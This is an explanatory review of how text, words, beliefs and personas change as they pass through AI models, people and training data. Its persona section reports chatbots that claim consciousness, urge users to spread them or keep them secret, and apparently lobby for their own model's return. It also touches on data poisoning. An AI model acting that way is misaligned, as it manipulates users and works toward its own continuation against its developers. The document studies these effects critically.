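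The results for emotions depend on the intended reader. Five versions of a post about a new job each expressed one emotion. After the 100th retelling, the researchers asked the model to share the message with a human instead of another agent. The table gives the percentage of texts in which a language model judge still rated the original emotion as the main one.

| Original emotion | After 100 retellings to AI agents | After one more retelling, to a human |
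|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety survived a hundred retellings, but when a human reader was mentioned, it mostly disappeared in a single retelling, usually by turning into hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the mention activates the model's training to be helpful, which in practice means being positive. If so, the last step before a person reads a text may matter more than all the earlier steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others, such as that the model simply writes more politely to strangers.

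These results seem to contradict those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield, whose chains favoured bad news. The experiments differ in the model, the instruction and the measure. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara judged the tone, and a summary can mention an accident but leave out the anger about it. Newer training may also have changed what models pass on. Whatever the cause, there is no reason to expect one attractor for all AI-written text.

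Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave about 200 people per study either an original text or one from the end of a chain. People who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, against 42% for those who read the final version. Readers rated the final versions of the sweetener texts 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible than the originals on a 7-point scale. But the researchers had deliberately written the originals to sound far too timid or far too sure, so readers had good reason to prefer a moderate version. Readers noticed that the shortened news story was less informative, and they found the retold emotional posts less genuine.

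Running a hundred chains from one article gives a precise measure of what one model does to that article, but not of what it does to articles in general. Most of these studies used a single text or topic. For example, the finding that disgust almost disappeared comes from one post about a job. Perez and colleagues ran fewer chains per text but tested many more texts, and repeated their analysis with 100 of them, so their finding that chains converge is better supported. It is much less certain which particular facts, arguments and emotions survive.

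### Does the end of a chain reveal what the learners expected?

Research on *iterated learning* offers a theory of why chains converge. Each learner infers a language or rule from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), whose result Perez and colleagues discuss, showed that these chains can converge on the learners' *prior*, which is what they expected before seeing any examples.

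The two-state example can be rebuilt this way. Suppose each learner starts by giving version A a probability of 1/6, then hears one clue that points to the teacher's version 98.2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clue for A raises the probability of A to

(1/6 × 0.982) / (1/6 × 0.982 + 5/6 × 0.018) = 0.916

and a clue for B lowers it to 0.004. Suppose also that learners adopt each version with the probability they now give it. A learner whose teacher holds A then ends up with A in 0.982 × 0.916 + 0.018 × 0.004, or 90%, of cases. A learner whose teacher holds B ends up with A in 2% of cases. These are the rates from the earlier example, so A settles at 1/6, exactly the probability that learners gave it at the start.

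The same thing would happen with other numbers. If the teachers' versions are already in the proportions that learners expect, then learners hear the mix of clues they expect, and their updated beliefs average out to the beliefs they began with, so the proportions stay the same. With more reliable clues, the chain takes longer to reach these proportions, but it still reaches them unless the clues are perfect, in which case the starting proportions never change.

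The result depends on how learners choose. Suppose that they always adopt whichever version now seems more likely, and that clues are right only 80% of the time. A clue for A then raises its probability from one in six to just 44%, so every learner adopts B and A disappears in a single step. Something similar happens with people. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a miniature language with unpredictable variation and passed it on. The variation gradually died out, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. The end of a chain can therefore show the direction of a bias, but it is a poor guide to how strong the bias is in any one learner.

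*Searching for Structure* (2024) used this design with language models. The first generation learned random words for shapes that varied in colour and number, and each later generation learned part of the language from the one before. In earlier runs without generations, pairs of models had slowly made such a language more structured as they communicated in it. One language printed in the paper uses word endings to mark number. Nearly all the words for one object end in *-su*, those for two in *-pepi* and those for three in *-pitite*. Endings like these let a learner that has seen only part of the language guess words it hasn't seen.

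Models that rewrite a text, by contrast, don't learn anything between steps. Perez and colleagues avoid the idea of a prior partly because they doubt that models have expectations in the way people do. Their results are another reason for caution, because the same model's texts were pulled toward different end points, and with different strength, depending on whether it was told to rephrase or continue them. If the end of a chain revealed a prior, it would be the prior of the model under a particular instruction, and could change with the instruction.

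### Pictures and captions

If freedom strengthens attraction, attraction should be strongest when nobody tells the models what to keep. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested a loop of two models. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a description, LLaVA described the picture, and the new description went back to Stable Diffusion XL, for 100 rounds. The study used 100 very different starting descriptions and ran each at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

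One run started with a prime minister studying papers on a fragile peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious room decorated in red. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or rustic buildings. Hintze and colleagues call these pictures "visual elevator music". Descriptions changed quickly at first, but after about 20 rounds they changed by a steady amount each round. More randomness made each change larger but led to much the same motifs.

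The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, but 12 is a convenient description, not a count of distinct attractors. Their method divides any collection into as many groups as requested, and they chose the number beyond which more groups added little. Separate analyses for each level of randomness mostly gave 15 to 20 groups. The groups are also broad, with one containing sport and action and another containing natural landscapes and animals. The pictures had lost nearly all connection with their starting points, but they were not all alike.

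The pattern did not depend on one pair of models. Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioning models, ran each pair 40 times, and again found clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. A caption has room for only a few facts about a picture, and the image generator must fill in the rest with something typical. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze blames the training data, saying that what the training images have in common is "what we take pictures of".

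In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, Scimex reports, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds and then sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze and colleagues did not analyse these runs systematically, but this behaviour is what we would expect from the two-state example, where a chain can stay in one state for a long time and still leave it. The set of motifs and how often they occur stay stable, even though the picture in any one loop can change.

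### From chains to populations

Agents in a chain don't reply to the agents before them, but agents in a population can adjust to one another, and the group may then do something that no single member would. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with the *naming game*. As *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes the experiment, two agents drawn at random from a small population each choose a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gain if the words match and lose if they don't. Then another pair plays. No agent sees the whole population, yet after enough rounds all the agents use the same word.

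The winning word can be one that agents rarely choose on their own. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. It matters for safety testing because a developer who checks agents one at a time could find no preference in any of them and still end up with a population that has a strong one.

A small calculation shows how this is possible, though it isn't necessarily what happened in their experiment. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with word A or word B. After a failed match, an agent that used A switches to B 10% of the time, and an agent that used B switches to A 8% of the time. If each agent plays once a round and *x* is the share using A, then

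x' = x − 0.10·x(1 − x) + 0.08·x(1 − x) = x − 0.02·x(1 − x)

From an even start, A falls to 10% after about 110 rounds and then dies out, even though a test of the agents' first choices would have shown no preference. In a chain, where each retelling has a 10% chance of changing A to B and an 8% chance of changing B to A regardless of what other agents do, A would settle at 44% and never disappear. The same slight imbalance has a much larger effect in the population because agents switch only when they meet another that disagrees, and each agent using A meets users of B more often as A becomes rarer.

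Human groups also magnify small biases. Guilbeault and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which teams of content moderators judged controversial images from social media. The experiment produced the same kind of convergence as the studies of invented categories described earlier.

One objection to the experiments with models is that the models may be reproducing their training text. Researchers have written about the game for decades, so that text may include the finding that players end up agreeing. Critics argued in a paper that such behaviour is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that an observer couldn't tell it from recall of the training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agree that more work is needed. The objection is stronger against the finding that agents reach agreement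 than against collective bias. A model could have learned from its training text that a group settles on one word, but not which of several arbitrary words to settle on. Games with unfamiliar rules, in which known results from human groups would be a bad guide, would test both findings better.

Agreement can also break down. *The emergence of consensus* notes that most mathematical models treat consensus as permanent, but that real conventions sometimes change quickly, as attitudes to unmarried couples living together did. One possible cause is a *committed minority*, a group that keeps to its own variant whatever others do.

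The conformity model used earlier for restaurants gives an idea of how large such a group must be. Take a large population that uses A, and let a fraction *c* always use B. Everyone else picks B with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), where *x* is now the share using B. The share in the next round is

x' = c + (1 − c)·x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

If 15% of the population is committed, B settles at 20%, so the minority wins over only another 5% of the population. With 18% committed, B slowly gains ground, passes one half and takes over completely. The threshold is 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Someone who watched the population at 15% would have little warning that a slightly larger committed group would win everyone over. The threshold depends on how strongly people conform. If each person instead copied one random member of the population, a single committed person would eventually win over any finite population,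 though this could take a very long time in a large one.

An AI agent can stay committed to a position with only a fixed instruction, whereas people in a committed minority need conviction and can tire or change their minds. An operator can also add more agents cheaply, which makes it easier to pass a threshold on purpose. Operators who give their agents the same standing instruction could pass it by accident.

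Outside the laboratory it is harder to tell what spread and why. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in 2026, many agents may post the same joke or creed because it passed from one to another. People could also have told their agents to post it, or models with similar training could have produced it separately, just as unconnected image loops produced the same lighthouses. One way to test for transmission between agents is to give two copies of a model the same instructions, show the posts to only one, and see whether that copy becomes more likely to repeat the joke. Researchers also need to test whether the joke persists without the posts. The models in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains kept no memory between steps, so the text itself was the only record. If agents drop a phrase once they can no longer see the old posts, the custom lasts only while those posts are visible,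 unless developers later train new models on them.

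## What happens when AI output returns to training data and human speech?

Most of what a chatbot writes disappears with the conversation, but people publish some of it on the web. Readers may repeat what they find there, and AI companies collect text from the same pages to train new models. A variant can therefore spread from one model to readers and to the next model, whose output people publish in turn. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a new page can change an answer within hours, without any training.

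### Glue and Sydney

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of glue into the sauce. The advice matched a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. News sites repeated it, and one journalist baked such a pizza and ate some. In June, when people asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza, the summary drew on coverage of the earlier mistake. The output had returned through search, not training. People passed on the story of the mistake, which is a different variant from the recipe, and there is no sign that home cooks started using glue.

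In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript, and articles about Sydney spread across the web. In 2024 he reported that other companies' chatbots tended to describe him unfavourably, and he suspected that they had learned this from those articles. If he is right, one model's behaviour affected others through their training data. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish that data, and a chatbot with web search could have found the same articles while answering.

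### How alike are the answers?

The loop is more likely to narrow culture if models produce a narrower range of text than people do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests typical of chatbot use, such as writing a motto or an advertisement, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

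Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, which Jiang and colleagues offer just as a reference for the scale, but two advertisements for phone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times higher, but the difference is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

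The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of metaphors about time, which seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 such answers from 43 of the original models. It found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, with many rarer images making up the rest. Two groups therefore describe the answers poorly, but the answers are hardly more varied than the plot suggested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers nobody can tell whether the models narrowed the range of metaphors or reproduced it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

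The wording of a request also affects how often models repeat the most common idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, that idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Words that people pick up

Written text is weak evidence that AI has changed how people express themselves, because a writer can paste in a chatbot's sentence without adopting its vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words language models favour, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences, but the speakers may have been reading from scripts.

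*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since revised with data up to April 2026) examines whether words that GPT models favour became more common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The team identified these words by comparing human texts with versions that GPT models had polished. They then tracked the words through 824,634 podcast episodes that their software had classified as unscripted conversation. They forecast each word's use from other words that GPT did not favour and whose use had followed a similar course before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than forecast (95% interval 22% to 63%), but there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that GPT favoured most, 28 became more common,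 13 of them clearly so.

An experiment with 496 people suggests how a chatbot's word choices can spread to human speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The effect is about as large as in conversations between people, so a chatbot may influence each listener no more than a friend would, but it can talk to millions of people. The experiment covered only one session, so it provides little evidence about how long people keep using a word.

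The rise in some of the words did not last. By 2026, use of "delve" was 15% below its forecast in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all podcast categories. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains.

Kunmei Han's *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) explains both outcomes by extending the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of language change, in which the speakers of a language supply a pool of competing forms. Each person meets only some of these forms, depending on whom they talk to, and builds a personal way of speaking from them. Han adds language models before the speaker chooses. The models take in forms from a whole population, change the proportions of those forms in training, and deliver the result to people who never meet one another. This changes how often people encounter a form, but people still decide whether to use it.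 An unremarkable word can spread because people hear it more. Once listeners recognise a word as a sign of AI writing, using it may make a speaker sound insincere, and its *w* in the selection rule falls however often people hear it.

The podcast data fit this account but can't confirm it. As Han points out, newer GPT models used "delve" less at about the time the public learned to recognise it, so either change could explain the decline. Han also describes a 2025 study by Geng and Trotta, in which several publicly discussed ChatGPT words became rarer in academic papers after early 2024, but authors may have deleted them from AI drafts. A better test would compare words that models favour equally but the public recognises to different degrees.

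Han also distinguishes the spread of a form from a loss of variety. Suppose people choose between "delve" and "explore", and a share *p* choose "delve". The chance that two random speakers choose differently is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* rises from 1% to 10%, that chance grows from 2% to 18%. It peaks when *p* is 50% and falls back to 18% when *p* is 90%. So a model that promotes a rare word makes speech more varied at first, and less varied only if the word comes to dominate.

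Scientific writing may still be in the early part of that curve. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of preprint abstracts from 2010 to 2025. From 2023 onwards, the most common words changed faster from year to year, and the vocabulary grew more than expected from earlier trends. In a separate set of texts, GPT-3.5's answers had a slightly less varied vocabulary than people's. Adding a second kind of writer can widen the overall vocabulary even if that writer has a smaller range. But new research topics also bring new words, and a growing vocabulary does not show that ideas are becoming more varied. Han cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI ideas improved some aspects of people's creative writing but made the texts more alike.

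### Hearing one's own opinion back

When an AI repeats people's beliefs back to them, they may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this. In the model, people estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements and tell a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Each person counts the report as new evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion.

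With *N* − 1 people and one chatbot, let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the early evidence and everyone approaches the truth. Above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, new measurements stop mattering, and the group becomes certain of whatever its early evidence suggested. Even small weights can cross this threshold. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in both directions give exactly 1, and weights of 0.11 give 1.21.

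Qiu and colleagues conclude that such a group is certain to lock in a false belief, but "false" here includes estimates that are only slightly off. If 100 people make independent errors, most errors cancel, and the group may settle very near the truth. The result is more worrying when early errors are in the same direction, as they are when everyone has read the same mistaken article. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking can work against lock-in and that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

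They also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the same model acted as an "authority" and summarised all the agents' opinions, and the agents revised theirs after reading the summary. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but it is weak evidence about people, because the agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority and because copies of one model can converge for reasons that don't apply to people, as in the naming game.

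Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test. A separate analysis that followed the same heavy users across versions also pointed downwards, but the result on the main measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

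Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. For example, people might have brought a new version more of certain tasks because it was better at them. The data record what people typed, not what they believed, and cannot show that a new version had learned its views from earlier users.

### Training on the output of earlier models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model is trained on the output of the one before. They called the result *model collapse*: rare content disappears first, and later models produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data.

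Part of the cause is drift. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs in one text in 1,000, and a model reproduces its training data perfectly. If the next model learns from 1,000 of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The phrase is then lost permanently, because nothing in this simple case can reintroduce it. Real models also add errors, because no model fits its data exactly.

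In their main experiment, the team trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and then trained successive generations on each other's text. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. But when every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

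In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined that second condition, arguing that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the originals slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses still vanished.

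A simple statistical model explains the difference. Call the first model's error 1. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same error again, and after 100 generations the total is 100. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data in generation *i*, so it adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.63 after 100 generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Extra data alone are not enough. If each generation trains on a growing set of purely synthetic data, the terms are 1/*i*, the total is 5.2 after 100 generations, and it grows without limit.

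Other researchers still report collapse from tiny amounts of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse if error grows without bound. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In the example above, the error of 1.63 is bounded, so it is not collapse by the first definition. It is collapse by the second, because it is more than 100 times the error of about 0.01 that 100 batches of natural data would give.

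*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that, if sampling is the only source of loss, the number of generations before only one variant remains is roughly proportional to the size of the training set. With a million texts and 1,000 equally common variants, this would take millions of generations. Total collapse is therefore a distant danger, but rare variants can disappear much sooner.

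### When the loop narrows culture and when it widens it

Go shows how machines can add to what people do by supplying a variant that people had neglected. Teachers used to discourage an early invasion at the 3-3 point in a corner of the board. Later versions of AlphaGo often played it, professionals tried it, and it is now an ordinary opening move. Players could learn the move, use it without a machine and see whether it helped them win, so they had reasons to keep it.

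A variant that models tend to neglect depends more on the human text that remains in training. Suppose each model reproduces a rare expression only 90% as often as it occurs in its training data, and that a share *h* of each new training set is fresh human text, in which the expression keeps its old frequency. Its frequency in the training data then settles at

h / (1 − 0.9·(1 − h))

of the human level. That is 91% if half the text is human, 53% if a tenth is, and 9% if a hundredth is. With no human text the expression disappears. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that models stay stable only with a high enough share of real data.

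This calculation assumes that human writing stays the same. Yakura and colleagues argue that it no longer can, because people are picking up the models' habits. In the example where a tenth of the text is human, if people also move 5% of the way towards the models' usage in each generation, the expression's frequency no longer settles at a stable level. Once the decline is under way, it halves about every 30 generations. Only people who avoid the models' habits, revive old expressions or invent new ones can reverse this.

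Different models might also preserve different things, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concludes that this diversity reduces the loss of knowledge. But the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured between models suggests that the many models now in use may provide less protection than their number implies.

How much human text remains on the web is uncertain. Bentley and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT had revised more than a third of computer-science abstracts by early 2023, which would be a very fast change only months after its release. But computer scientists were early users, and revising a text is different from writing it, so the figure is a poor guide to new web pages. Any estimate for the whole web also has to separate pages that a model wrote from pages that it only polished. That becomes harder as people adopt words typical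 of AI writing and developers train newer models not to use them.

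## Do AI personas spread by selection?

A *persona* is a recognisable character that a language model displays in conversation. In spring 2025, Reddit users began posting about chatbot personas that, as far as anyone knows, no company had designed. The personas claimed to be conscious, constantly talked about spirals and recursion, and often encouraged their users to post text that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. If some of these texts spread better than others, and new personas resembled the ones they came from, then personas would be cultural variants under selection. But many chatbots could also have produced the same character independently.

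### What the accounts had in common

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, called these characters *spiral personas*. She read hundreds and perhaps thousands of user accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. In a typical case, a user of GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, announced in April that their chatbot had "awakened". The account soon filled with the persona's manifestos, and the user's earlier interests disappeared. The user and the persona signed posts together and called themselves a "dyad".

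Some pairs then took up a project, such as founding a forum, campaigning for AI rights or sharing text that spread the persona. Lopez calls a short prompt that brings out such a persona a *seed*. A *spore* is a fuller record that lets one particular persona continue in a new chat or in another company's model. By July some users were posting chatbot text without adding anything of their own, so two chatbots were in effect replying to each other. Lopez arranges these stages by month partly for clarity, and the order varied. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update from March 2026, she estimates that about 30% of cases involved a project.

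OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a burst at the start of April. She thinks the main cause was an update to the model on 27 March. Users often credited a feature that let ChatGPT refer to past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the burst had begun. A release that became notorious for flattering users came at the end of April, also too late to have started the burst. The timing is not enough to establish that the March update was responsible, and Lopez did not know what OpenAI had changed in it.

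Her sample can't show how common the personas were, because she searched public posts for the pattern and recorded the cases that fitted. She guesses, with little confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all, or one for every 80,000 to 400,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users. A commenter pointed out that most people post nothing online, so the total could exceed a million unless the personas were very good at getting quiet users to post. A persona that asked its user to keep the relationship secret would not appear in the sample.

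The same problem affects her list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group, and some of these traits may be common among people who post about conscious chatbots for any reason. She also decided herself which cases were harmful. She claimed that most were, but when a commenter objected that she had not supported this, she agreed that she might have overstated it and softened the wording.

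In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Lopez mostly lacked such logs. The "spirals" in the title are conversations that escalate, whatever symbols appear in them. The team labeled the messages with a language model, whose labels agreed with human ones about as well as human labels agreed with each other. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so much more often in longer conversations. But many of the 19 people came from a support group, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so this study can't measure prevalence either.

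### The pattern and the persona

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asks what we should expect to see if spiral personas behave like parasites. He argues that the parasite, the thing that replicates, is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, rather than the persona or the person who posts on its behalf. The persona is more like a symptom, in the way that a cough helps spread a cold virus even though the person coughing means no harm.

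If personas spread by selection, a character's apparent intentions can differ from the effects of its text. Suppose a chatbot persona gently tells its user, with apparent sincerity, that it fears being forgotten, and asks the user to share its words. If readers pass on frightened messages more often than cheerful ones, frightened personas will become more common, whether or not they are good for their users. Douglas adds that a pattern could spread more if its personas seem to suffer, or even if they do suffer. So a persona's kindness is no evidence that the pattern behind it is harmless, nor is harm from the pattern evidence that the persona is lying.

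Biologists expect parasites to differ in *virulence*, the harm they do to a host, according to how they spread to new hosts. Douglas applies this idea to four routes. On one of them, a lasting relationship with a user, the persona survives only as long as the user keeps coming back, so a persona that put its user in hospital would not survive. He therefore expects little harm on this route, and perhaps some benefit to both sides. But he worries about a persona that takes as much of a user's devotion as it can while leaving them just able to function. The biological comparison is loosest on this route, because someone who talks to the same persona for a year has not passed it to anyone, and the persona has spread only if each new chat counts as a new copy.

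A user who recruits others in public has to stay well enough to post, but perhaps not for long. If a user's posts recruit one new person every ten weeks, users must keep posting for more than ten weeks on average for the number of cases to grow. If the posts recruit one person a week, two weeks is more than enough, and a persona could do serious harm soon afterwards without slowing its spread. A visibly unwell advocate probably persuades fewer people, but Douglas notes that a breakdown attracts attention. That attention could help the persona spread, an effect with no close parallel in most diseases.

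Uploading a manifesto once may be enough for a persona to spread through training data. What happens to the user afterwards doesn't affect that spread, so a persona can do more harm to its user on this route than on any other and still spread. This can happen without anyone intending it, because articles about a persona can also end up in training data, as the coverage of Sydney may have. Sydney is also the best-documented persona for studying this route, and *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides 4,536 fairy tales by 12 models for tracing how personas pass between them. Douglas cites research on data poisoning in which the amount of planted text needed to affect a model did not grow with the size of the training set. If that holds for personas, a few thousand posts could matter even in a huge training set. But developers release new models months apart, so a pattern that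 relied on this route would go through few generations.

A persona could spread without a user if agents passed text directly to other agents. Selection would then neither limit nor favour harm to people. Douglas says it is unclear whether such patterns would become harmful. He is concerned because many of the worst human epidemics came from animal pathogens that had not adapted to keeping people alive. In most of the exchanges that Lopez saw in 2025, people still copied and pasted the text, so spread without users hardly existed. Agents on a network such as Moltbook, however, can post for themselves.

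### Do new personas inherit anything?

Even if people copy a seed thousands of times, selection can't improve it unless differences between seeds lead to differences between the personas they produce. Suppose researchers score personas from 0 to 10 on how strongly they urge users to share them. The average is 4, but the personas that give rise to new ones average 6. If *h* is the share of that difference which the new personas inherit, their average is

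z̄' = 4 + h·(6 − 4)

With full inheritance, the next generation averages 6, and with *h* at 0.1 it averages 4.2. If *h* is zero, the average stays at 4, so the number of spiral personas could grow enormously without any evolution. In the Price equation, the transmission term would cancel the selection term.

Much of the evidence suggests that new cases inherit little from old ones. Lopez reports in her update that the behaviour usually seemed to appear without a seed, and that GPT-4o would produce the themes with little encouragement. In her original survey, some users were upset to find insights they had thought were their own in other people's posts, which would be odd if they had knowingly copied them. Many of the forums had about ten subscribers, and only the founder posted. A commenter compared seeds to prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits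 almost no information, because the other proteins could already take that shape.

Models from more than one company showed this tendency. Anthropic had reported that when two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked to each other, their conversations tended to drift towards spiritual themes, sometimes with strings of spiral emoji. Commenters on Lopez's essay argued that Claude could not have learned this from the posts of April 2025, because its training data ended earlier. Others replied that Claude's behavior and the posts could both have come from older material, such as the transcripts that hobbyists had published of models discussing their own awareness. If so, some of the tendency was inherited through training data before anyone began counting cases.

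There is better evidence that a particular persona can carry over from one chat to the next. One of the people studied by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into many conversations and kept revising it. This is copying with variation, although the user chose the revisions. A commenter on Lopez's essay reported moving one persona from ChatGPT to Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but said that models that reason before they answer tended to drop it. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half brought out a persona of the right kind, which shows that seeds can work. To estimate *h*, researchers would have to give many copies of one model different seeds and see whether judges could match each persona to its seed, then repeat the test with the seeds those personas wrote.

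Inheritance seems fairly strong within one user's chats and weak, or at least unproven, between users. Selection could shape the whole population only if inheritance were also strong between users.

### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, was a rough test of how much the personas depended on that one model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, after users protested. An OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. Lopez saw fewer spiral posts from August, though new cases still appeared. By her March 2026 update, about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about spirals.

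The timing of the decline fits Lopez's explanation better than its size does, because ordinary loss of interest could also produce a fall of a half. If 10% of accounts stopped each month regardless of what OpenAI did, 52% would have stopped after seven months. Lopez reports no figures for similar accounts devoted to something else, and anyone willing to pay could still use the model.

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app altogether. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users had lost access in August. Even so, 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people, 80 times the upper end of Lopez's estimate for spiral personas, so most people who stayed with GPT-4o must have had a reason other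 than a spiral persona.

National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* gives some idea of those reasons. It cites a *Wired* report on research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from when OpenAI first tried to remove the model. In more than a third of the posts, users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and some users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors.

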